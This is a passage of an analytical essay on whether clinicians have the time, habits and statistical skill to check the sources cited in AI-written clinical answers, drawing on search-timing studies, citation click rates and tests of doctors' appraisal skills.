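Later researchers timed searches in electronic references. In *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform*, Ejaz, Tsui and colleagues (2025) had an observer shadow junior doctors looking after emergency admissions at a hospital in north Wales. Ten used the hospital's intranet and their usual websites and apps. Another ten, observed some months later, could also use Medwise.ai, a search engine that used AI to find passages in the hospital's guidelines.

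For *Performance of a Web-Based Reference Database With Natural Language Searching Capabilities* (2023), Rui, Garabedian and colleagues watched over video calls as 43 Boston clinicians each worked through seven invented cases. The clinicians used a combined version of DynaMed, a disease reference, and Micromedex, a drug reference.

| Clinicians | Date | Questions | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
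| Family doctors in Iowa | Published 1999 | Real | Under 2 minutes |
| Hospital doctors in Wales, usual sources | 2022–23 | Real | 41 seconds |
| Hospital doctors in Wales, AI search | 2023 | Real | 88 seconds |
| Doctors, physician assistants and one nurse practitioner in Boston | 2021 | Test cases | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Pharmacists in Boston | 2021 | Test cases | 2 minutes 26 seconds |

The Boston times are probably somewhat shorter than they would be in practice, because the researchers picked questions that the reference works could answer and started the clock only after the participant had read the case. But participants were thinking aloud in a tool that most of them hardly knew, which would have slowed them down.

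The Welsh doctors who used the AI search engine took about twice as long per search as the other group, and their searches were no more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence about AI because the groups were small and unmatched, the interface was new to its users, and the software predated the language models that now write cited answers. The AI group made 3.9 searches per shift and spent just under six minutes on them in total, while the other group made 6.7 and spent about four and a half minutes. The observer did not follow the doctors while they were consulting or examining patients, so these figures leave out any searches made then.

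Participants in a 2005 experiment by Westbrook and colleagues took much longer, averaging 6.1 minutes to answer a question with an online evidence system. The experiment was a controlled test with no patients waiting. Van der Vegt and colleagues used it to plan their own experiment.

Clinicians' own estimates are longer still. Kritz, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2013), in *Utilization and Perceived Problems of Online Medical Resources and Search Tools*, surveyed 500 European doctors in 2011 and found that they were willing, on average, to spend 10 to 20 minutes on a complex question. This doesn't necessarily contradict the shorter times that observers recorded, because a doctor can spend 40 seconds on each question during the day and 20 minutes on a hard one in the evening. But doctors may not search for as long as they say they would, and the respondents were volunteers who answered an online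 questionnaire, most with more than ten years' internet experience. Even among these doctors, 44% of those who regularly saw patients said they never went online during a consultation, and only 24% did so often or always. General practitioners complained of a lack of time more often than specialists did (59% against 43%).

For ordinary questions during working hours, then, the observed averages run from under a minute to about two and a half minutes.

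### How long a check would take

Suppose a clinician receives an answer with eight statements, each citing a different paper. No study has timed a full check of such an answer in the clinic, so the figures here are assumptions. Opening a link and getting past the journal's banners might take 15 seconds, and reading a 250-word abstract takes about a minute. Checking eight papers would then take ten minutes, and checking six such answers a day would take an hour.

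That hour is only enough to confirm that the papers exist and that their abstracts contain the claims. It leaves no time to look up exclusion criteria or judge whether the studies are sound. At five minutes per paper, which is still fast for reading methods and results, checking one answer takes 40 minutes.

Answers can also have far more than eight references. Lotan and colleagues counted about 33 per answer in OpenEvidence, and skimming 33 abstracts at the same speed would take 41 minutes.

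The observed searches, by contrast, took about two minutes, including the time spent finding and reading the information. Even if clinicians spent all of that time checking, they would have 15 seconds for each of the eight statements, enough to open the link but not to read the source. The check may also take longer than the consultation itself. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite an international review in which the average primary care consultation lasted less than five minutes in 18 countries with about half the world's population.

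The premise that clinicians have time to check answers is therefore false if it means routinely checking whole answers while they work. It is more plausible for a single statement. On these assumptions, reading one abstract takes about 75 seconds, which is no longer than clinicians already spend on a question. Several statements may also rest on the same guideline or reference entry, so one document could cover half the answer. Some decisions can also wait until the evening.

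### An experiment with a clock

A short search might be good enough if clinicians could work faster under pressure without losing accuracy. Van der Vegt and colleagues tested this in the experiment the nicotine question came from. Their 109 participants were 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses, so the results are mainly about people who had nearly finished their training.

The participants first answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, taking an average of 34 seconds per question. For 14 questions they chose from "yes", "no", "conflicting evidence" and "don't know", and the other two needed an answer of a word or two. They then answered the same questions with a search engine that covered 733,138 full-text articles. A countdown timer was visible throughout, and a warning appeared 30 seconds before the end.

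The limits were three, six or nine minutes, based on the average of 6.1 minutes in Westbrook's experiment and roughly one standard deviation either side of it. Every participant worked under all three limits, on different questions, in a randomized order. The timer paused while the search engine was fetching documents, so a slow connection did not reduce anyone's time.

After each question, participants rated the time they had been given. The researchers classed the pressure as high if a participant said there was "nearly enough" time or less, medium if there was "just enough", and low if there was more than enough. They left out 85 cases in which the participant had not searched and six in which the system had failed. The remaining 1,653 came out as follows:

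| Pressure the participant reported | Questions | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 580 | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 475 | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 598 | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Searching helped in all three groups, but it helped nearly three times as much under low pressure as under high pressure. Students, physicians and nurses showed similar patterns. (The paper's abstract gives the gains as 32% under low pressure and 6% under high pressure, which doesn't match its own table. A reader who checked a citation to this study against the abstract alone would come away with the wrong figures.)

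Under high pressure, participants corrected fewer of their wrong answers and made more right-to-wrong changes, replacing a correct first answer with an incorrect one after consulting a source or a system. A hurried search can therefore introduce errors as well as fail to correct them. Some of these changes may only have undone lucky guesses, since the first answers were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three options. But luck alone doesn't explain why the changes were more frequent under pressure.

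A more serious problem is that the study relied on participants' own reports of time pressure. Someone who has searched for several minutes and found nothing is likely to report too little time, whatever the limit was. Hard questions would then produce both more complaints about time and more wrong answers, even if the time limit had no effect. The first answers hint at this, since they were slightly worse on the questions that participants later called rushed, though the researchers report no significant difference at that stage. The researchers assigned the time limits at random, so comparing the three-minute, six-minute and nine-minute questions would have been cleaner, but the published table groups the answers by reported pressure.

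The participants also worked at home without supervision and could have looked elsewhere for answers or asked a friend. They saw each question twice, so some may have improved just by thinking it over. Neither weakness would easily produce a difference between results under high and low time pressure. Shortage of time therefore seems to make searches less useful, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

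If anything, the experiment's participants had easier conditions than clinicians have at work. The shortest time limit, three minutes, was longer than the average time clinicians took in any of the workplace studies. Participants also had only one question to deal with, and no patient waiting or phone ringing.

More encouragingly, participants who felt rushed were also much less confident in their answers, so they had some idea that hurried answers were weak. A clinician who doubts an answer might ask a colleague or postpone the decision.

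The participants in the experiment were searching for an answer, not checking one that a program had written. Van der Vegt and colleagues took their results as a reason to build tools that deliver information directly, because choosing and reading documents takes too long for busy clinicians. A cited answer does this, so their evidence suggests it could help. But a clinician who checks the answer properly has to repeat much of the work that the tool was supposed to save.

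### What AI has changed

The strongest objection to these figures is that they are based on older tools, and AI could free up time for checking. If a cited answer arrives in seconds, a clinician who used to spend two minutes searching might read it in 40 seconds and have 80 seconds left, enough to read one abstract.

It could also lead clinicians to ask more questions and check no more than before. The Welsh shifts are weak evidence for this, because the two groups differed much less in total search time per shift than in time per search. Doctors may have a roughly fixed amount of time for looking things up, and fill it with many short searches or a few long ones. But each group had only ten doctors, and the AI group was more experienced and so may have needed fewer answers.

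AI also weakens the other old barrier, doubt that an answer exists, because a chatbot answers nearly any question, including ones the medical literature hasn't settled. Clinicians may therefore pursue many questions they used to drop, and some of those will have poor evidence behind them.

The best information on actual use comes from a study that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the researchers analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified American clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce.

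Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that a language model classified 51.9% of the questions as concerning clinical decisions. Treatment was a much more common subject than diagnosis, which accounted for only 13.9%.

These totals work out at only about 285 questions per clinician over two and a half years, although many joined late. The company's figure of more than 20 million consultations a month is a better guide to current habits. If a consultation is one question, each active user asks roughly 28 a month, or one or two per working day. By the older estimates, clinicians pursue three to six questions a day, so OpenEvidence probably handles only some of the questions they look up.

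The study has an important conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published it, licenses its journals to the platform. Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026) reports both facts in an article for Swiss doctors and adds that the researchers measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor the effect on patients. The conflict matters less for counts of users and questions, which are hard to distort by interpretation, than it would for a claim that the tool improves care. But the study can't show whether clinicians had time to check what they read. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers rarely measure how often clinicians compare an answer with its source.

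The finding most relevant to verification is that many questions fell outside the clinician's own field. The share ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, and even the lowest figure is large. It was highest in emergency medicine, probably in part because emergency doctors treat every kind of illness, so a question about an irregular heartbeat may count as cardiology even if they see one every day.

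A reference tool is most useful for questions outside the clinician's field, but those questions also take the longest to check. A cardiologist who reads an abstract about a heart drug knows the usual dose, the rival treatments and probably the trial. A skin specialist reading the same abstract has to look up half of these. The minute per abstract assumed earlier is therefore too short for many of the questions clinicians ask. Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospital doctors about their use of AI and found that they used it mainly to supplement their own decisions. That is a sensible safeguard, but it helps less when doctors ask because they have no opinion on the question.

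*JAMA* published the study with an editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross, *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*. According to Jeannot, they warn that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the finding applies to the patient. They also ask whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that would teach them to reason.

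Jeannot advises doctors to check the cited sources for every answer that guides a treatment, especially outside their own field. About a third of physicians' questions concern treatment, so a physician who asks 28 questions a month would have about nine answers to check. At ten minutes each, the checks would take an hour and a half a month. Many doctors could probably find that much time over a month, but they would often need the ten minutes while the patient was still in the room. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants would spend more time checking, because they send the platform more questions per month than physicians do.

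## How often readers open cited sources and when it is worth their time

The best evidence on the third premise, that readers open the sources, comes from websites that record clicks. The largest set of records covers Wikipedia, whose numbered references look much like those in a cited AI answer and have the same official purpose of letting people check where a statement comes from.

### A month of clicks on Wikipedia

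For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in March and April 2019. They excluded Wikipedia's editors, who might open references for other reasons.

Readers clicked at least one link in the reference list in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. The articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and readers never clicked 93% of them during the four weeks.

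Somewhat more readers looked at a reference without opening it. On a desktop computer, resting the mouse on a footnote number brings up a small box containing the reference. Readers did this for more than a second in 1.4% of page views.

Piccardi and colleagues compared about 198,000 pairs of articles matched on length, topic and popularity, and found that readers tended to click citations more often in the lower-quality article of each pair. In a similar comparison by length, the click rate was 0.68% for short articles and 0.27% for long ones. The researchers also followed 120,000 articles that grew between October 2018 and April 2019, and found that these drew fewer citation clicks after they grew.

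Piccardi and colleagues think this probably happens because the article lacks information readers want, rather than because it looks unreliable. The links readers chose fit that explanation. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular, and on science pages readers were more likely to click a reference if it contained the word "free" or "pdf". Someone who opens an obituary probably wants to read it rather than check a claim, so even 0.29% may overstate how often readers check anything.

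### Clicks on AI answers

For many searches, Google shows an AI-written summary with links to sources above the results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked a source cited in it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

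The researchers could not see the pages as users had seen them, so they repeated the searches in April, collected at most three links from each summary, and counted a click if the next address the user visited matched one of those links. They therefore missed clicks on a fourth source or on one that had since disappeared from the summary. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary. These errors probably shift the 1% a little, but not enough to make clicking common.

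Users who doubted a summary could also have opened an ordinary search result. Including those clicks, users went directly from the page to any listed source in about 9% of visits, and many of those users were presumably just looking for a website.

Members of the same team later reanalysed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. Pages with summaries still had fewer clicks on results, though the gap was narrower for longer searches. The researchers cannot say whether the summaries caused the difference. They also note that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

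People click more often when they want the documents themselves. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses the logs of Asta, an AI research tool for scientists. Users clicked a link in at least 15% of the reports that Asta wrote to help them find papers. In its reports answering scientific questions, the average click rate was 5.5% for those that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% for the rest, the reverse of the pattern on Wikipedia. The paper treats a click as a sign that the report was useful, which is reasonable when the user has asked for papers.

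*When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches* describes a health library that counted clicks on the links in searches its librarians had done for patrons. No AI was involved, but the links led to material similar to what clinical AI tools cite. Patrons opened only about a tenth of the links to research papers, but a much larger share of the links to UpToDate, a pre-appraised reference work. They opened 14% of the links to free full text in PubMed Central, compared with 6% of the links to PubMed, which mostly lead to abstracts.

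| Readers | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia readers, mobile | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.13% |
| Wikipedia readers, desktop | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.56% |
| Google users | Visits with a click on a source in the AI summary | 1% |
| Scientists using Asta | Paper-finding reports with a click on a link | At least 15% |
| Health library patrons | Links to research papers with at least one click | 10% |
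| Health library patrons | Links to UpToDate with at least one click | 38% |

The library's figures are not directly comparable with the others because they are shares of links, not of pages or reports. A clinician who opened 10% of the links in an answer with 33 references would open about three papers, which is a lot.

### What clinicians say they do

No maker of a clinical AI tool appears to have published how often its users open citations or how long they spend on the cited pages, although the companies could probably work this out from their logs. The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence doesn't provide these figures either.

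In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, Park, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2026) surveyed medical students and junior doctors in Illinois in early 2025 about their use of generative AI. Of those who answered, 77% said they verified the AI's sources most of the time or always, and 67% said they compared its output with textbooks or other trusted sources that often. But only 49 of the 347 eligible trainees answered, and 36 of the 49 were students. People who check their sources may also be more likely to answer a survey about responsible use.

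Other surveys measure use or trust, but not checking. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues got answers from 54 of the 70 clinicians in their hospital department. They asked how often respondents used AI for various tasks, but apparently not how often they checked the answers. epocrates, which makes a reference app for clinicians, covered 519 clinicians in its *Survey* (2026). About 82% named lack of trust as a problem, rising to 89% among those who used AI. Distrust evidently doesn't stop people from using the tools. It might lead them to check the answers, but epocrates gives no figure for that.

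Interviews give a better idea of how clinicians check AI answers. According to *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany mostly compared answers with guidelines and with what they already knew. Some also looked at the sources the model supplied. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors said they relied on gut feeling, reread the answer and challenged the model with further questions. One preferred Perplexity because it showed which sources it used, which lets a doctor check a source's reputation without opening it. Looking at the references gave these doctors "a sense of security", as one would expect if citations work as credibility cues.

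### Reports, clicks and reading

The 77% and 1% figures describe different acts by different people, so the gap between them does not necessarily show hypocrisy. "Verify" in a survey can mean anything from glancing at a journal's name to reading a trial's methods, and people tend to overstate habits that their profession approves of. The 1% comes from members of the public, who were often settling a trivial question. A clinician deciding on a patient's treatment has a stronger reason to check the source. The true rate for clinicians is probably between the two figures.

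Even complete click data from a clinical tool would miss some checking. A cardiologist may already know the results of a well-known trial that the tool cites. Another reader may find enough in a preview, or check the answer in the hospital's guideline instead of opening the link. Clicks can also overstate checking, because a reader may hit a paywall and give up, or open a paper out of curiosity about something else. Records of how long the page stayed open would help distinguish a glance from a reading, but a page can also stay open while the doctor is away seeing a patient.

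An average click rate also doesn't show who opens sources or for which answers. If clinicians open sources for 1% of answers, one clinician in a hundred may be checking everything, or every clinician may be checking the 1% of answers that worry them most. The second pattern would catch far more of the serious errors with the same number of clicks. The argument about citations depends on how often readers open the source when the answer is wrong, which no log records.

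### When a check pays

Leaving a source unopened can be a reasonable decision. Three minutes spent on a reference are three minutes taken from something else, and most answers do not need correcting. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong enough to affect the patient's care, and *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error. *L* is the loss the clinician avoids by finding the error, and *c* is the effort the check takes. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of a clinician's time.

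Suppose that *p* is 5%, *d* is 50% and *c* is 3 minutes. Checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and reveals, on average, 2.5 of the five wrong answers. That is 120 minutes per error found, so checking is worthwhile only if *L* is worth more than 120 minutes. The clinician should skip the check if the worst outcome is a slightly weaker skin cream and a ten-minute return visit, but the check is well worth the time if the patient could bleed and spend a week in hospital.

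Checking takes the clinician's time, but the patient suffers most of the loss from an error, so *L* has to include the patient's share. Clinicians who consider only their own time will check too little. Legal liability partly corrects this. Ashoo, the physician who divided verification into three tasks, warned in a webinar for epocrates that doctors who accept a summary without checking it are risking their licences.

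The same reasoning applies to how far a check should go. Suppose that reading an abstract takes 75 seconds and reveals 30% of errors, and that spending five more minutes on the methods and results reveals another 20%. With *p* at 5%, the abstract is worth reading if *L* is more than about 83 minutes, but the methods and results are worth reading only if *L* is more than about 500 minutes. For many moderately important decisions, then, a clinician would be right to read only the abstract.

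The formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. A hurried reader may misunderstand a source and drop a correct answer, as some of van der Vegt's participants did. If this happened with 3% of correct answers, 100 checks would lead the clinician to drop about 2.9 correct answers and only 2.5 wrong ones. If dropping a correct answer is as serious as accepting a wrong one, such checks would do more harm than good, however high the stakes.

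### What happens as answers improve

When answers improve, *p* falls and each check is worth less. The table keeps *d* at 50% and *c* at 3 minutes. The last column assumes a clinician checks all of the roughly 28 answers that an active OpenEvidence user gets each month.

| Chance that an answer is materially wrong | Loss needed to justify a check | Average time between errors found |
|---|---|---|
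| 5% | 2 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 10 hours | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 100 hours | 6 years |

Finding an error every six weeks reminds a clinician why checking matters, but a clinician who checks everything and finds nothing for years will probably stop, perhaps even when an error would be dangerous. Younger doctors may never acquire the habit. Nonalgorithmic points out that OpenEvidence's heaviest users, relative to their numbers, are still developing their clinical judgment.

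This prediction is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The nearest parallel is the Wikipedia articles that got fewer clicks as they grew, but their readers may have found what they wanted on the page. Asta's better reports got more clicks, although its users had a different reason for clicking.

Patients are not necessarily worse off when clinicians check sources less often, because the answers may have become more accurate. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, clinicians check half of all answers, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error half the time. They catch a quarter of the errors, so 3.75% of answers mislead them. If the error rate then falls to 1% and they stop checking altogether, only 1% of answers mislead them.

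However, clinicians will miss almost all of the errors that remain, and there could still be many. At 20 million consultations a month, an error rate of 0.1% means 20,000 materially wrong answers. These errors may also be harder to spot than earlier ones, since developers tend to fix the obvious errors first. If a software update made the answers worse again, clinicians who no longer checked would be slow to notice.

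### Choosing which answers to check

One objection to the formula is that clinicians do not know *p* for the question in front of them. Researchers can estimate an average, and questions from real practice are a much better basis for this than examination questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded evaluation using 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had put to OpenEvidence. But a tool that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong 0.1% of the time about common drugs and 20% of the time about rare diseases.

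Clinicians' own impressions are a poor substitute for checking sources, because those who rarely check will find few errors and conclude that there are few. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions did not correlate with the quality of the citations.

The usual reply is that clinicians don't need an exact *p* if they can pick out the answers that most need checking. They can judge by how unfamiliar the subject is and by the stakes, since they usually know whether a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse. Choosing well can catch many more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a clinician has time to check 100. A random 100 would include about five of the wrong answers. If the clinician's judgment is good enough for the 100 to include 25 of them, the same effort catches five times as many errors.

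Judging by the stakes follows directly from the formula, since clinicians know *L* best. Unfamiliarity is a more complicated guide, because specialists reject many wrong answers on sight. One of the German trainees said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* likewise suggests that clinicians may be able to tell right from wrong answers in their own field but not where they have only general knowledge. An answer that a non-specialist has accepted is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that a specialist has accepted.

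But a non-specialist is also slower to check the source and less likely to find the error in it. Invented figures show how these effects can cancel out:

| Reader and check | *p* after a first reading | *d* | *c* | Loss needed to justify the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist opens the source | 1% | 70% | 2 minutes | 4 hours 46 minutes |
| Non-specialist opens the source | 4.5% | 35% | 5 minutes | 5 hours 17 minutes |
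| Non-specialist asks a specialist | 4.5% | 70% | 3 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |

On these figures, the non-specialist has much more reason than the specialist to doubt the answer but no more reason to open the paper. Asking a colleague is the better check. A guideline or an UpToDate entry could serve the same purpose, which may be why the library's patrons preferred such sources.

Checking the source whenever a subject is unfamiliar would also mean checking too many answers. Clinicians ask about subjects outside their field so often that they have to decide which sources to open mostly by what is at stake. But people can misjudge the stakes in a field they don't know. A doctor who doesn't know that a common antibiotic can interact dangerously with the patient's statin sees a routine question about a dose and has no reason to open the source.

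## How well clinicians judge the evidence they find

The fourth premise of the argument for citations is that clinicians can judge what is in the sources they open. Any clinician can do the easy parts, such as confirming that a guideline recommends a drug. Deciding whether a trial justifies using the drug takes critical appraisal, and doctors have mostly done poorly on tests of the statistics involved.

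### What a reader has to work out

A reader appraising a trial first examines its design, asking whether the researchers assigned treatments at random, followed nearly all the patients to the end, and reported the outcome they had set out to measure. The reader then has to interpret the results, which often include confidence intervals and relative risks, both of which are easy to misread.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. In the British data on nicotine replacement, the rate of heart attacks after a prescription was 1.27 times the usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.97. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a ratio, they calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale:

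ln(1.27) ± 1.96 × 0.223

The last number, calculated here from the published interval, is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between repetitions. The result runs from −0.198 to 0.676, which converts back to 0.82 and 1.97.

A ratio of 1 means no change, and the interval includes 1, so the increase is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A hurried reader can wrongly conclude either that nicotine replacement raises the risk by 27% or that it doesn't raise the risk at all. The data are compatible with anything from an 18% fall to a near doubling. With four times as much data and the same ratio, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from 1.02 to 1.58, so the same 27% increase would be significant.

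Relative risks cause a different problem, because they can make a small benefit sound much more impressive. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey that described an imaginary screening test, which lowered deaths from a cancer from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. That is a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 0.4 per 1,000, so doctors would have to screen 2,500 people to prevent one death. An AI answer could accurately report either figure.

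The absolute benefit also depends on the patient's risk. If 200 in 1,000 people would otherwise die, the same 20% reduction prevents one death for every 25 people treated. A clinician who reads only the relative figure also needs to know the patient's own risk to work out the benefit.

### Tests of statistical knowledge

Doctors' ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide. Windish, Huot and Green (2007), in *Medicine Residents’ Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature*, tested 277 residents, doctors in specialist training, at 11 programmes in Connecticut. About 88% said they were at least fairly confident about P values, but only 59% could interpret one. (A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect.)

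In *Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination*, Collins, McCall and colleagues (2023) gave 55 surgeons a biostatistics test. It had 20 multiple-choice questions built around clinical cases, and none required a calculation.

| Question | Residents answering correctly | Surgeons answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a double-blind study | 87.4% | 92.7% |
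| Interpret a relative risk | 81.6% | 96.4% |
| Interpret a 95% confidence interval and its statistical significance | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Interpret a Kaplan–Meier analysis, which tracks survival over time | 10.5% | 12.7% |
| Average for the whole test | 41% | 55% |

The residents' figures represent those programmes fairly well, because three quarters of the available residents completed the test, which was given during a lunchtime teaching session. The surgeons are much less representative. Only 4.5% of those invited took part, 52 of the 55 participants had reviewed papers for journals, and they took the test online, where they could have looked up answers. All of this probably raised their scores, so the average surgeon may well know less.

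Experience doesn't seem to help clinicians judge evidence. Windish and colleagues found that residents who had graduated at least 11 years earlier scored about 12 percentage points lower than new graduates, after adjusting for other differences, though there were only 11 residents in the earlier group. Older surgeons also scored lower than younger ones.

### Whether the tests measure the right skill

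Some questions may have tested definitions more than understanding. Collins and colleagues accept that confusing wording may explain some of the low scores, since respondents had to choose among options that differed only slightly.

In *What Do Anesthesiologists Know about p Values, Confidence Intervals, and Correlations* (2017), Schober, Bossers and colleagues tested 65 delegates at a European anaesthesia congress and printed the questions, so readers can see how much the wording matters. Only 28% chose the correct definition of a 95% confidence interval, which refers to repeated studies. Another 35% chose the statement that the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Statisticians reject that statement for an ordinary confidence interval, because the true value is fixed and a particular interval either contains it or doesn't. But a doctor who believes it will usually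 draw the same conclusion about a treatment as one who knows the correct definition. If both answers count, 63% understood the interval well enough for practical purposes.

The other 37% chose answers that could mislead them, such as that the interval contains about 95% of the sample's data. A doctor who believes this could take a narrow interval to mean that nearly all patients respond alike, when it only means that the study measured the average precisely. Only 15% answered the question about P values correctly. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so some respondents must have believed a wrong answer was right.

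Some evidence also suggests that statistical knowledge and appraisal are partly separate skills. In *Statistical literacy and scientific reasoning & argumentation in physicians*, Schmidt, Zottmann and colleagues (2021) gave 71 German-speaking doctors a statistics test and asked them to judge four pieces of evidence, one of them a brochure advertising herbal drugs. The doctors averaged 59% on the statistics test and 77% on the judging task, which was scored against the researchers' own ratings. The two scores were not significantly correlated. It is encouraging that doctors who can't define a confidence interval may still recognize an advertisement, but a sales brochure is much easier to see through than a flawed trial in a good journal, and a study of 71 people could easily miss a modest correlation.

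The test scores therefore exaggerate how badly doctors read evidence. They don't measure how often misreadings affect decisions, and Collins and colleagues say there is no evidence on whether such misreadings make doctors worse at applying research.

### Screening statistics

The survey by Wegwarth and colleagues comes closer to a real decision. In 2010 and 2011, 412 American primary care doctors each considered two imaginary screening tests, both based on real data about prostate cancer. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other lowered deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000. About 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend the first test, and 23% said the same of the second.

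Only the second result is evidence that screening saves lives. Suppose a group of patients are diagnosed with cancer at 67, when symptoms appear, and all die at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the patients still die at 70, five-year survival is 100%, even though nobody has lived longer.

Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients with progressive cancer are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. If screening adds 2,000 people with harmless cancers, 2,400 of 3,000 are alive and survival rises to 80%, even though the same 600 people have died.

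The 23% is not necessarily a mistake, since a doctor may reasonably think that preventing 0.4 deaths per 1,000 is too little to justify a programme, and the survey didn't mention any harms from the tests. The 69% is harder to defend. In a separate question, 76% of the doctors said that better survival rates prove that screening saves lives, almost as many as the 81% who said the same of lower mortality in a randomized trial.

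Checking the citation would not catch this kind of error. If an AI answer recommended a screening test because of its survival figures, a doctor who opened the source would find the same figures and probably become more confident.

### Stopping at the abstract

Many doctors don't read the details they would need to appraise a study. In *Journal Reading Habits of Internists* (2000), Saint, Christakis and colleagues surveyed 264 American specialists in internal medicine, who said they read only the abstract of 63% of the articles they looked at. Those with training in epidemiology gave similar answers. These are old self-reports about reading journals, and a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment might read further, but would also have less time.

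Abstracts can make a treatment look better than the results justify. Boutron and colleagues tested how this affects clinicians in a randomized trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014). They took abstracts that presented a cancer treatment favourably although the trial's main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote them to remove the overstatement. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half a rewritten one. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

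The effect is modest and could be close to zero. The clinicians who read the overstated abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so they may have sensed something was wrong. They still had a better opinion of the treatment. An AI system that works from abstracts can pass on the same overstatement, and a reader who checks the answer against the abstract will find that the two agree.

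### What happens when clinicians consult sources

Knowledge tests can't show whether sources help. Several teams have tested this directly by having clinicians answer questions, search for evidence and answer again.

In *Factors associated with success in searching MEDLINE and applying evidence* (2002), Hersh, Crabtree and colleagues studied 45 medical students and 21 nurse practitioner students searching MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers. Westbrook and colleagues' 2005 experiment had 75 doctors and senior nurses use a system with six sources. In a 2006 study by McKibbon and Fridsma, summarized by Preddie in *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*, 23 primary care doctors chose their own electronic sources. For *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (2013), McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues had about 110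 primary care doctors search PubMed, and chose questions so that half the first answers were right.

| Experiment | Answers | Right before | Right after | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues, 2002 | 324 | 32% | 46% | – | – |
| Westbrook and colleagues, 2005 | 600 | 29% | 50% | 33% | 7% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma, 2006 | 46 | 39% | 41% | 13% | 11% |
| McKibbon and colleagues, 2013 | 440 | 50% | 60% | 19% | 9% |

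The last two columns are shares of all answers. For two experiments by Hersh's team, McKibbon and colleagues give right-to-wrong rates of 4.5% and 10.5%. (The published figures for Westbrook's experiment don't quite add up. The changes imply that about 54% of answers were right afterwards, not 50%.)

Sources helped on average in every experiment, though the gain in the smallest experiment was one answer. Every team that counted changed answers also found that some participants went from right to wrong. In the 2013 experiment, 84 of the 218 wrong answers became right (39%), and 41 of the 222 right answers became wrong (18%).

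Some of those losses would have happened without a search. The doctors in that experiment answered 14 questions twice but looked up only four. On the others, about 6% of the right answers still became wrong. Searching seems to have roughly tripled that rate.

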